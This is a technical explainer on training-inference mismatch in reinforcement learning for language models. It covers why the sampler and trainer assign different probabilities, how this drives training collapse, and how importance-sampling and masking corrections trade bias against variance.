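# Discarding or correcting mismatched samples in reinforcement learning for language models

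## What is a high-discrepancy sample, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the training software changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can check the answers, as with mathematics problems, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

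For speed, most training systems divide this work between two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the changes to the weights. The model is called the sampler when the inference engine runs it and the trainer when the training engine runs it. Both use the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token (a word or piece of a word). In practice the probabilities differ, usually very slightly but occasionally by a lot. This difference at the same weights is called the training-inference mismatch.

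A high-discrepancy sample is a token or a whole response to which the sampler and the trainer give very different probabilities. Each training team sets its own cut-off.

### The training loop

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The sampler generates several responses to each prompt, drawing each token in turn at random from the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary. The grader gives each response a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer computes the probability of every token in the responses and adjusts the weights.

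The adjustment relies on a quantity called the score: the gradient of the log-probability that the trainer gives a token. It is the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ to make that token more probable. The policy-gradient formula combines scores with rewards:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

The change in weights that raises the average reward fastest is the average of reward times score, taken over responses $y$ that the model $p_\theta$ itself generates. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token contributes its own score, multiplied by the reward of the whole response.

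The subscript $y \sim p_\theta$ means that the responses must come from the same distribution whose gradient the trainer takes. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) points out that the formula requires two passes through the model, one in the sampler to write the response and one in the trainer to compute the gradient. If the two passes give different probabilities, the formula no longer holds. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the problem explicit by rewriting the update with two distributions, vLLM's for the responses and FSDP's for the gradient.

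Most current systems replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is how much better a response scored than the average response to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) computes it from a group of responses to one prompt. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes GRPO as an adaptation of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that uses these group comparisons instead of a separate model that estimates each token's value.

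GRPO also inherits PPO's clip. Teams often split a large batch of responses into mini-batches and update the weights after each one, so by the second mini-batch the trainer has already moved away from the weights that produced the responses. PPO therefore tracks a ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

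where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. With that value, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

### Three log-probabilities and two ratios

Each sampled token therefore has three log-probabilities:

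| Symbol | Engine | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| $\log q$ | sampler | those that generated the token |
| $\log p_{\text{old}}$ | trainer | those that generated the token |
| $\log p_\theta$ | trainer | current |

The token's three probabilities form two ratios, which *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names separately. The mismatch ratio, $k = p_{\text{old}}/q$, compares the training and inference engines at the same weights. The update ratio, $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, measures how far the model has moved by comparing two sets of weights in the training engine. Their product, $p_\theta/q$, measures the total difference between the model that generated the token and the model now in training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this factorization to argue that the usual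 token-by-token update approximates the true objective only while both ratios stay close to 1.

PPO's clip normally applies only to $\rho$. At the first update on a batch from a freshly synchronized sampler, the current weights are the old weights, so $\rho$ equals 1 for every token and the clip has no effect, however far $k$ is from 1. Some systems skip the middle log-probability and clip $p_\theta/q$, which combines engine differences and policy changes in one ratio.

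To compute $k$, a team has to save $q$ when the token is generated. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, stores it with each response because a probability that the trainer recomputes later may differ from the one used to sample the token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists two bookkeeping errors that look like mismatch. First, under top-p sampling the engine draws only from the most probable tokens, but it may report probabilities that ignore this restriction. Second, converting a response to text and back may split it into different tokens. Yao and colleagues ran into the reporting problem and had to patch vLLM to return the probabilities it had actually used.

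### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Even with correct records, the inference and training engines compute different numbers. An inference engine produces one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, while a training engine has the finished response and can process all positions in parallel. Engineers tune each engine for its workload and give the two different kernels, the small programs that each carry out a single operation on a graphics processor. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) also lists differences in model definitions, batch shapes and ways of spreading the model across processors. The trainer needs memory for gradients and optimizer data, while the sampler needs it for a cache of earlier tokens, so the best way to divide the model is rarely the same for both.

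Some architectures use different algorithms for training and generation. Models with Gated DeltaNet layers, for example, process text in chunks during training but token by token during generation. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, yet Jiang measured differences of up to 0.25 between individual outputs of such a layer. Marek and Ryabinin add that mismatches can also come from different bugs in two independent codebases.

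Identical formulas give different results because computers round. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so each addition can discard some, and the order of the additions determines which. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit format that cannot represent 2.5 and rounds it to 2. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. Real models use more precise formats but add far more numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sums the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

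The order of addition can depend on circumstances unrelated to the response. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and got identical bits each time. But changing the number of rows in the batch changed the result for the first row, because the kernel divided the sums differently among the processor's cores. An inference server's batch size varies with its load, so the same text can receive slightly different probabilities at different times. A rounding difference in one layer alters the input to the next, and so on up to the probabilities of the next token (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026, *Sampler Replay*).

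Low precision makes each rounding error larger. Most training runs use BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of magnitudes but has only 7 fraction bits, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, also 16 bits long, has 10 fraction bits, and its next number above 1 is about 1.00098. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the coarseness of BF16 the root cause of the mismatch. That is a reasonable account when both engines run in 16 bits, but many teams also quantize the sampler, which adds further error. They store its weights, intermediate values or cache in 8 or even 4 bits to generate faster, while the trainer keeps 16. In Li and colleagues' runs on two small Qwen3 models, the gap in log-probability was about 0.02 per token with an 8-bit sampler and below 0.001 with a BF16 one. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025)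 reports that, in mixture-of-experts models, the gap between an 8-bit sampler and a BF16 trainer widened as the models grew.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router rates many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through the few with the highest ratings. In an ordinary (dense) model, a tiny change in a layer's input causes a tiny change in its output. But if two experts have almost equal ratings, a rounding difference can swap one for the other, sending the token through a different sub-network.

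*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the training and inference engines send the same token to different experts. The team used the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B to answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the inference engine, then passed the same text through Megatron, the training engine. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer. The team also estimated the KL divergence between the engines, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. It was 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were roughly ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

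Those two models differ in more than their routers, so comparing them is not enough to show that routing causes the gap. But when Ma and colleagues made the trainer reuse the sampler's expert choices, the divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense figure. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. The differences between engines stayed near zero in a dense model, as did most of those in a mixture-of-experts model, but a minority of the latter were very large. These large differences became more frequent as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

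Some of this variation arises inside a single engine. Ma and colleagues ran the same sequences through Megatron twice and got a divergence of 0.00084 between the two passes, more than half the gap between Megatron and SGLang. For such a model, $\log p_{\text{old}}$ is noisy, and so are both ratios that depend on it.

### Outdated weights

Staleness is the difference that arises because the sampler runs older weights than the trainer. It would exist even if the two engines did exactly the same arithmetic. Mini-batches create a little staleness, because the trainer has already updated its weights by the time it processes the later ones. Asynchronous training creates much more. The sampler generates while the trainer updates, which avoids leaving processors idle, but the sampler receives new weights only occasionally.

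A response can become stale while the sampler is still writing it or while the finished response waits in a pool, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) counts the trainer's updates in these two periods separately. Staleness is worst in long tasks. Marek and Ryabinin note that some coding episodes end within minutes while others can last hours or days, and several versions of the model may write different parts of one response. *FlashREINFORCE* builds each batch from whichever responses finish next, so a batch the trainer has never used before can still contain text from several old versions.

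Mismatch and staleness also behave differently over time. Li and colleagues measured both over 40 training steps. The gap from an 8-bit sampler stayed near 0.02 per token. With a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights, the gap grew about a hundredfold, because each update moved the trainer further from the weights that generated the responses. A team can therefore tell little about the cause of a large $p_\theta/q$ until it splits the ratio into $k$ and $\rho$.

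### How large the gaps are

To isolate the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine that shares its kernels and model code with the trainer and reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The paper also tracks the absolute gap between $\log p_{\text{old}}$ and $\log q$ in a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap in each batch was small, but the largest gap came close to 1.0.

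They also traced one sentence from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition problem. The sampler, set to pick the most probable token every time, wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines gave nearly identical log-probabilities at most positions, but at "that" they ranked different tokens first. The trainer's most probable token there was a colon followed by a blank line, with a log-probability of −0.577, or a probability of about 0.56, so it gave "that" at most 0.44. Yao and colleagues reported even larger gaps, with some tokens having a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

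A gap in log-probability converts directly into a mismatch ratio. Suppose the sampler gives a token a log-probability of −1.5 (a probability of 0.22) and the trainer gives it −0.5 (a probability of 0.61). Then

$$k = e^{-0.5 - (-1.5)} = e^{1} \approx 2.72$$

If the two values were swapped, the ratio would be $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. A gap of 0.02, typical of the 8-bit sampler, gives a ratio of only 1.02 or 0.98.

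A response can have a high discrepancy without containing any extreme token, because its ratio is the product of its token ratios and small gaps can add up. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group, found that the gaps also spread wider at later positions in a response. In Li and colleagues' runs with the 8-bit sampler, the log-probability gaps of long responses summed to 8.9, so the two engines' probabilities for the same text differed by a factor of more than 7,000.

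A training team that finds the token with a ratio of 2.72 has three options. It can keep the token at full weight, as if the engines agreed, and accept an error that in some runs causes training to collapse. It can weight the token by its ratio, which is importance sampling. The ratio is usually truncated, so under a cap of 2 the token would enter the update with weight 2. Or the team can drop the token. A masking rule that accepts only ratios between 0.5 and 2 would set the token's weight to zero, and a stricter rule might reject the entire response.

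## Why can a small mismatch make training collapse?

Some training runs improve steadily and then fail suddenly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, had four such failures while using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a dense model, to solve problems over several turns with tools. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. The gradients became enormous and the model collapsed, and the usual fixes did not help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so they never trained on samples from outdated weights, but they failed too. This led the team to suspect the gap between the inference and training engines.

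Training can collapse early in mixture-of-experts models. *Every Step Evolves* (Ling Team, 2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes a test of uncorrected GRPO on a smaller model with 16.8 billion parameters. The reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps, while the gap between the two engines' probabilities grew rapidly.

A growing mismatch in a failing run could be the cause of the failure or a symptom of it. To find out which, a team has to remove the mismatch and leave everything else unchanged.

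### Training without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* makes this comparison with VeXact, the engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The researchers trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems, once with vLLM as the inference engine and once with VeXact. They used REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide or distort the effect.

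The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition held out for validation, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 in validation. With the dense model Qwen3-1.7B, rewards and gradients were likewise unstable under vLLM and much steadier under VeXact.

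The 30B comparison used only one random seed, but other experiments support it. The researchers repeated their later GRPO experiments on Qwen3-1.7B with two more seeds, and tried another dataset and a small Llama model. VeXact was the more stable engine each time. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, in which a run with different kernels in the sampler and trainer earned less reward over 100 steps than one where the two produced bitwise-identical results.

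However, a mismatch does not always ruin a run. Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same 30B model for 800 steps with an 8-bit sampler and no correction, and training remained stable. When they also stored the sampler's cache in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. Their data and response lengths differed from those in the VeXact experiment, so the size of the mismatch alone does not predict when a run will fail.

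### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin show why rounding errors do not average out, even over millions of tokens. They analyze the expected update at a single prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far.

Let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler give to each possible next token $v$, and let $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ be that token's score. If the trainer itself chose the next token, the average score would be zero, because probabilities always sum to 1:

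$$\sum_v p_v s_v = \sum_v \nabla_\theta\, p_v = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p_v = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This property keeps training honest. If every response earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn, and the expected update is zero.

In practice the sampler chooses the token, so the average score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_v q_v s_v = \sum_v (q_v - p_v)\, s_v$$

Subtracting the zero sum above gives the second form, in which $\bar{s}$ depends directly on the gap between the two distributions. $\bar{s}$ is generally not zero when they differ.

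For any two random quantities, the average of their product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. Applied to the reward $R$ and the score of the sampled token $y_t$, this gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R\, s_{y_t}]}_{\text{expected update}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\, s_{y_t})}_{\text{signal}}$$

The signal depends on which tokens lead to high rewards, so it is the part the model learns from. The drift depends on rewards only through their mean, so it contains no information about which token was better. It vanishes when the sampler and trainer agree.

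The vector $\bar{s}$ is the negative gradient of $-\sum_v q_v \log p_v$, the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train one model to imitate another. Drift therefore makes the trainer imitate the sampler, including the sampler's numerical errors, when the mean reward is positive, and pushes it away from the sampler when the mean reward is negative.

GRPO centers rewards within each group of responses to a prompt, so the advantages average to zero over the group. This reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the average advantage is not zero at prefixes where the chance of a correct response differs from the prompt's average, as it usually does. Suppose a quarter of all responses to a problem are correct. A response that starts well might reach a prefix from which three quarters of the continuations are correct. The average advantage there is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, so drift pulls the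 trainer toward the sampler. After a mistake that no continuation recovers from, the average advantage is −0.25, so drift pushes the trainer away from the sampler.

### How syncing weights creates a feedback loop

Developers routinely fine-tune a model on text from people or from a very different model, without correcting for the difference in probabilities. Such imitation does not by itself make training collapse, because the target is fixed and the model stops changing once it gets close. In reinforcement learning, however, the target moves, because the sampler receives a copy of the trainer's new weights after each update.

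A toy model with only two possible tokens, "yes" and "no", makes the difference visible. Let $z$ be the raw output that determines the trainer's probability of "yes", with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no", so the sampler's average score is

$$\bar{s} = q(1-p) - (1-q)\,p = q - p$$

Suppose that the trainer starts at $p = 0.50$, that a numerical error in the inference engine always adds 0.08 to $z$, and that every response earns a reward of 1. The sampler then gives "yes" a probability of 0.52, and the expected update to $z$ is 0.02 times the step size. If the sampler kept its original weights, $p$ would rise to 0.52 and stop. But if the sampler receives the new weights after each update, the error adds 0.08 to the new $z$, so the sampler's probability of "yes" stays above $p$. With a step size of 1, $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.90 in about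 170 updates and continues toward 1, even though every response earns the same reward.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this reasoning on Qwen3-1.7B with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They created a controlled mismatch by slightly altering the sampler's weights, then trained the model with and without updating the sampler. With a fixed sampler, training was stable only when correct responses earned 1 and wrong ones 0. When the sampler was updated regularly, those rewards were the least stable and group-centered rewards were the most stable. The drift formula predicts the result with the updated sampler, since rewards of 1 and 0 have the largest positive mean. Negative rewards probably failed with the fixed sampler for a different reason: training can keep lowering the log-probability of a wrong response without limit because the sampler keeps producing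 it.

The loop also explains why a mild mismatch can go unnoticed for a long time. Drift adds a little error at each step, so a larger mismatch should cause an earlier collapse. In experiments on Qwen3-0.6B with three levels of artificial noise in the sampler's weights, training with one method collapsed at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the noise increased. Marek and Ryabinin think this accumulation explains why some teams found 8-bit sampling stable while Microsoft's AI team saw runs diverge with a 16-bit sampler.

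Score centering, which subtracts $\bar{s}$ from each score, stabilized training under severe quantization without any reweighting. This is their best evidence that drift causes the instability. They tested it with deliberately large mismatches and short responses, as a substitute for long runs under mild mismatch that they could not afford. It is less certain whether drift dominates in those longer runs.

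*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) points out that GRPO often collapses in multi-turn tasks with tools, while PPO remains comparatively stable. Mismatch alone does not explain this difference, but the drift formula may help. PPO subtracts a separate model's estimate of the expected reward at each prefix. If that estimate were exact, the mean advantage at every prefix would be zero and there would be no drift. An imperfect estimate could still remove much of it.

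### Why PPO's clip does not prevent the collapse

The VeXact paper tested whether GRPO's clip, which REINFORCE lacks, makes it safer, using Qwen3-1.7B and splitting each batch into mini-batches. There are two common ways to get the old probability in the denominator of GRPO's ratio. Under recomputation, the trainer processes the finished response again, and the ratio is $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$. Under bypass, the system reuses the sampler's recorded probability, and the ratio is $p_\theta/q$.

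| Run | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputation | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further |

Recomputation fails because its ratio has $p_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator, although the responses come from the sampler, $q$. To see the effect on the update, the researchers measured each unclipped token's contribution to the loss as $-(\rho - 1)A$, which has the same gradient as the usual loss and is zero before the trainer's weights change. They computed it twice for the same tokens, once with $p_{\text{old}}$ as the denominator of $\rho$ and once with $q$.

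The average contribution stayed near zero when the denominator was the sampler's probability. When it was the trainer's probability, the contributions of tokens with positive and negative advantages separated, and those of tokens with negative advantages shifted upward more. A positive contribution from a token with a negative advantage means that the token's probability has risen since the model generated it, although training should have lowered it. Random errors would not depend on the sign of the advantage, so the mismatch was biasing the updates.

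Many teams watch for problems by monitoring an estimate of the KL divergence between the current and old policies, but this estimate did not reveal the bias. Under recomputation, it stayed close to the VeXact run's value for the first 700 steps, by which time the reward had fallen by half.

Bypass correctly uses $q$, the distribution that generated the response, as the denominator, but the numerator and the gradient still come from the trainer. An update can raise a token's probability in the trainer because of details of the trainer's arithmetic, without a matching improvement in the sampler. Such progress is useless because the rewards are for responses the sampler generates. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats improvement of the sampler's policy as the real objective.

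An experiment in the VeXact paper tested this explanation by training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and recomputing the probabilities of past responses after each update. A token with a positive advantage should become more probable, and one with a negative advantage less probable. During the first 10 steps, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when VeXact was used. The mismatch therefore misdirects updates from the start, but ten steps are too few to link those errors to the loss of reward hundreds of steps later.

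### Does the mismatch itself grow?

In the two-token example, training goes wrong even though the engine's error never changes. Several teams have described a more dangerous feedback loop, in which training also widens the gap between the engines. Zhao and colleagues saw the gap grow across token positions as they trained mixture-of-experts models. The Ling Team offers a theorem describing such growth.

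Let $\delta_t$ be the KL divergence between sampler and trainer at step $t$. The theorem considers an update of size $\mu$ in the direction $g_t$, the expected gradient on the sampler's responses. It splits $g_t$ into the correct gradient $g_t^\star$, which would come from the trainer's own responses, and a bias $b_t$. For a single token, this bias consists of the drift plus the difference between the signal measured under the sampler and under the trainer. The proof needs four conditions:

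1. The divergence changes smoothly with the weights, so that its gradient varies at a rate of at most $L$.
2. The bias pushes the weights in a direction that increases the divergence, with a strength of at least $c\,\delta_t$ for some $c > 0$. In symbols, $\langle \nabla\delta_t, b_t\rangle \ge c\,\delta_t$.
3. The correct gradient changes the divergence at a rate of at most $M$ in either direction.
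4. The whole gradient has a length of at most $G$.

For step sizes up to a limit $\bar\mu$, a second-order expansion of the divergence then gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \ge (1 + c\mu)\,\delta_t - \kappa\mu, \qquad \kappa = M + \tfrac{L}{2}\,\bar\mu\, G^2$$

Once the divergence reaches the threshold $2\kappa/c$, the growth term is at least twice the subtracted term, and so

$$\delta_{t+1} \ge \left(1 + \tfrac{c\mu}{2}\right)\delta_t$$

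Above the threshold, the divergence grows exponentially for as long as the conditions hold. If $c\mu$ were 0.02, it would grow by at least 1% per step and double in about 70 steps. Between $\kappa/c$, which is half the threshold, and the threshold itself, the first inequality still guarantees growth, but at a slower rate. Below $\kappa/c$ it does not guarantee growth, which would fit a run that looks healthy for a long time before it fails.

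The theorem depends mostly on the second condition, which the proof assumes and which is not obviously true. When the mean reward is positive, drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler, which would shrink the gap if the sampler stayed fixed. Even with regular syncing, the gap need not grow. In the two-token example, the KL divergence falls from about 0.0008 to 0.0003 as the trainer's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The first condition is also doubtful for mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny change in the weights can switch a token to another expert and make the divergence jump. The theorem therefore describes how a runaway gap would behave, but experiments are needed to tell whether a real model satisfies its conditions.

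Yiming Dong and colleagues, in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, provide some. They start from the credit that each token receives. Sampling from $q$ instead of $p_{\text{old}}$ has the same effect on average as multiplying each token's weight by $1/k$, the inverse of its mismatch ratio. Some tokens get too much credit and others too little. The trainer therefore maximizes the intended objective plus an unwanted extra term, approximately

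$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{i,t} \mathrm{Cov}\big(X_{i,t},\; 1/k_{i,t}\big)$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in response $i$ to the intended objective. If contributions and numerical errors are correlated, the optimizer can improve its objective by strengthening that correlation instead of solving more problems. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grader.

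The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of $k$ over all tokens in a step. The researchers started with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO was stable, and the mismatch did not show the abnormal growth. They then deliberately misassigned credit by multiplying the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. All three factors made the mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Reducing the weight of these tokens had a similar effect.

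Random weights with an average of 1 made the updates noisier without favoring any kind of token, and the mismatch did not grow abnormally. This contrast with the injected bias is the strongest part of the study because it separates the effect of bias from that of noise. It also shows that a biased objective can widen the gap between two engines whose code has not changed. However, the injected bias was artificial, so the experiment does not establish how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from the engines' own errors. Token-level clipping also seems to contribute, since the mismatch grew faster in the team's GRPO runs with tighter clipping.

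Dong and colleagues also report that improbable tokens have the widest spread of mismatch ratios, and that the average ratio for these tokens falls further below 1 as training continues. This distorts credit assignment more, which widens the mismatch again. The feedback loop may explain why restarting from an earlier checkpoint or changing the order of the data did not prevent collapse once the loop had begun. The researchers caution that models, data, engines and hardware can each produce other kinds of instability.

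All three accounts blame a persistent bias that enters the weights and feeds back into training through the next batch of responses. They differ on whether the mismatch has to grow. The Ling Team and Dong and colleagues saw it grow in mixture-of-experts models. In Li and colleagues' small dense models, the numerical discrepancy between the engines stayed roughly constant, and only staleness fed back into later updates. Expert routing may explain the difference. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a product of the optimization and proposes controlling it with a learning-rate schedule. On that view, a mismatch that is small at the first step may not be small by the thousandth.

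## What does reweighting correct, and when does it become unstable?

Drift arises because the sampler generates the tokens while the trainer computes the gradients. Importance sampling addresses this without discarding any data by giving more weight to responses that the sampler generates less often than the trainer would, and less weight to those it generates more often. With exact weights, the average update is the same as if the trainer had generated the responses, but individual updates can become much noisier because a few samples may receive very large weights.

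### Correcting an average

Let $f(y)$ be any quantity that depends on a response $y$. Multiplying and dividing by the sampler's probability $q(y)$ turns an average over the trainer's distribution $p$ into an average over the sampler's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f] = \sum_y p(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

Li and Liu (2025) take $f$ to be reward times score, which gives the policy gradient in terms of the sampler's responses:

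$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\, w(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) \,\big], \qquad w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

When both models run the same weights, each factor is a mismatch ratio $k_t$. The product covers only the tokens that the model writes. The probabilities of tool outputs cancel because a tool returns the same result whichever engine called it.

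The identity holds only if the sampler can generate every response that the trainer can. Top-p sampling breaks this condition because it excludes some tokens, and no weight can restore a token that never appears. The training software must also treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation of an open-source training library, shows that otherwise the product rule adds a term containing $\nabla_\theta w$, and the trainer optimizes the correction factor along with the reward.

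In GRPO, the weight multiplies the clipped objective:

$$k \cdot \min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Li traces this form to Decoupled PPO, which Hilton and colleagues proposed in 2021. If a team clips $p_\theta/q$ directly, adding the weight would count the correction twice.

A choice between two tokens shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose the sampler gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the trainer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The common token's ratio is 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and the rare token's ratio is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The weights average 1, as exact weights always do:

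$$0.99 \times 0.909 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1$$

Their variance is the average squared weight minus 1, which is 0.82.

Now suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Without weights, the drift is the gap between the two engines' probabilities, as in the earlier "yes" and "no" example, which here is $0.99 - 0.9 = 0.09$. With exact weights, the common token has a score of 0.1 and contributes $0.9 \times 0.1$, while the rare token has a score of −0.9 and contributes $-0.1 \times 0.9$. These cancel, so the drift is zero.

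The weighted update is zero only on average. In a batch of 50 samples, the rare token is absent about 60% of the time, and the weighted update is then +0.091. If the rare token appears once, the update is −0.091, and if it appears twice, −0.27. Without weights, the updates in the first two cases would be 0.10 and 0.08. Exact weighting therefore replaces a nearly constant error with errors that vary more from batch to batch but cancel over many batches.

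### One token or the whole response

The full product $w(y)$ applies the same weight to every token in a response. Many systems instead multiply each token's score by that token's ratio, $k_t$. Yu and colleagues note that this corrects for the mismatch in how likely the next token is after a given prefix, but not for the mismatch in how often the prefix occurs.

Suppose the trainer would begin 50% of its solutions with algebra, but the sampler does so in only 40%. Per-token weighting gives the token that opens an algebraic solution a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If the two engines agree on every later token, those tokens get a weight of 1, so their updates count as 40% of the batch when they should count as 50%. Multiplying the ratios across the whole response fixes this by giving every token in an algebraic solution a weight of 1.25. The product also corrects for mismatches in what follows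 each token, which matters because a token's reward depends on a continuation that the sampler wrote.

Exact token ratios are still enough to remove drift. At any prefix, they turn the sampler's average score $\sum_v q_v s_v$ into $\sum_v p_v s_v$, which is zero. The remaining error is in the signal, because the rewards come from the sampler's mix of prefixes and continuations.

Li and Liu compare the two kinds of weight by their effect on one training step. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the average reward $J$, and let the estimated gradient $\hat g$ have bias $b$ and total variance $V$. If the slope of $J$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, a step of size $\eta$ satisfies

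$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta + \eta \hat g)\big] - J(\theta) \;\ge\; \eta \lVert g \rVert^2 + \eta \langle g, b\rangle - \tfrac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\lVert g + b\rVert^2 + V\big)$$

A smaller step makes the variance term less important because that term scales with $\eta^2$, and a larger batch reduces $V$ itself. Neither change shrinks the bias term $\eta\langle g, b\rangle$ relative to the expected progress per step, which also scales with $\eta$. High variance slows training, but a large enough bias moves it in the wrong direction.

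### How the errors grow with length

Li and Liu give a bias of order $T^2 \Delta_{\max}$ for token ratios, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two models at any prefix. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the two-token example it is 0.09.

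Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) have since corrected several derivations in the post that began this analysis, but a short argument gives the same growth rate. After token-level weighting, the choice at position $t$ follows the trainer's distribution, while the other $T-1$ choices still follow the sampler's. Switching one of those choices to the trainer's distribution changes the average of any quantity of size at most $B$ by at most $2B\Delta_{\max}$. If $B$ is the largest possible size of reward times score for one token, the contribution of each position is off by at most $2B(T-1)\Delta_{\max}$. Adding up all $T$ positions gives

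$$\lVert \text{bias} \rVert \le 2B\,T(T-1)\,\Delta_{\max}$$

The whole-response product has no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially. For one token, the variance of the ratio is $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_q[k^2] - 1$, a quantity known as the chi-squared divergence. If it is at most $\chi^2_{\max}$ at every prefix, then multiplying $T$ ratios gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] \le (1 + \chi^2_{\max})^T$$

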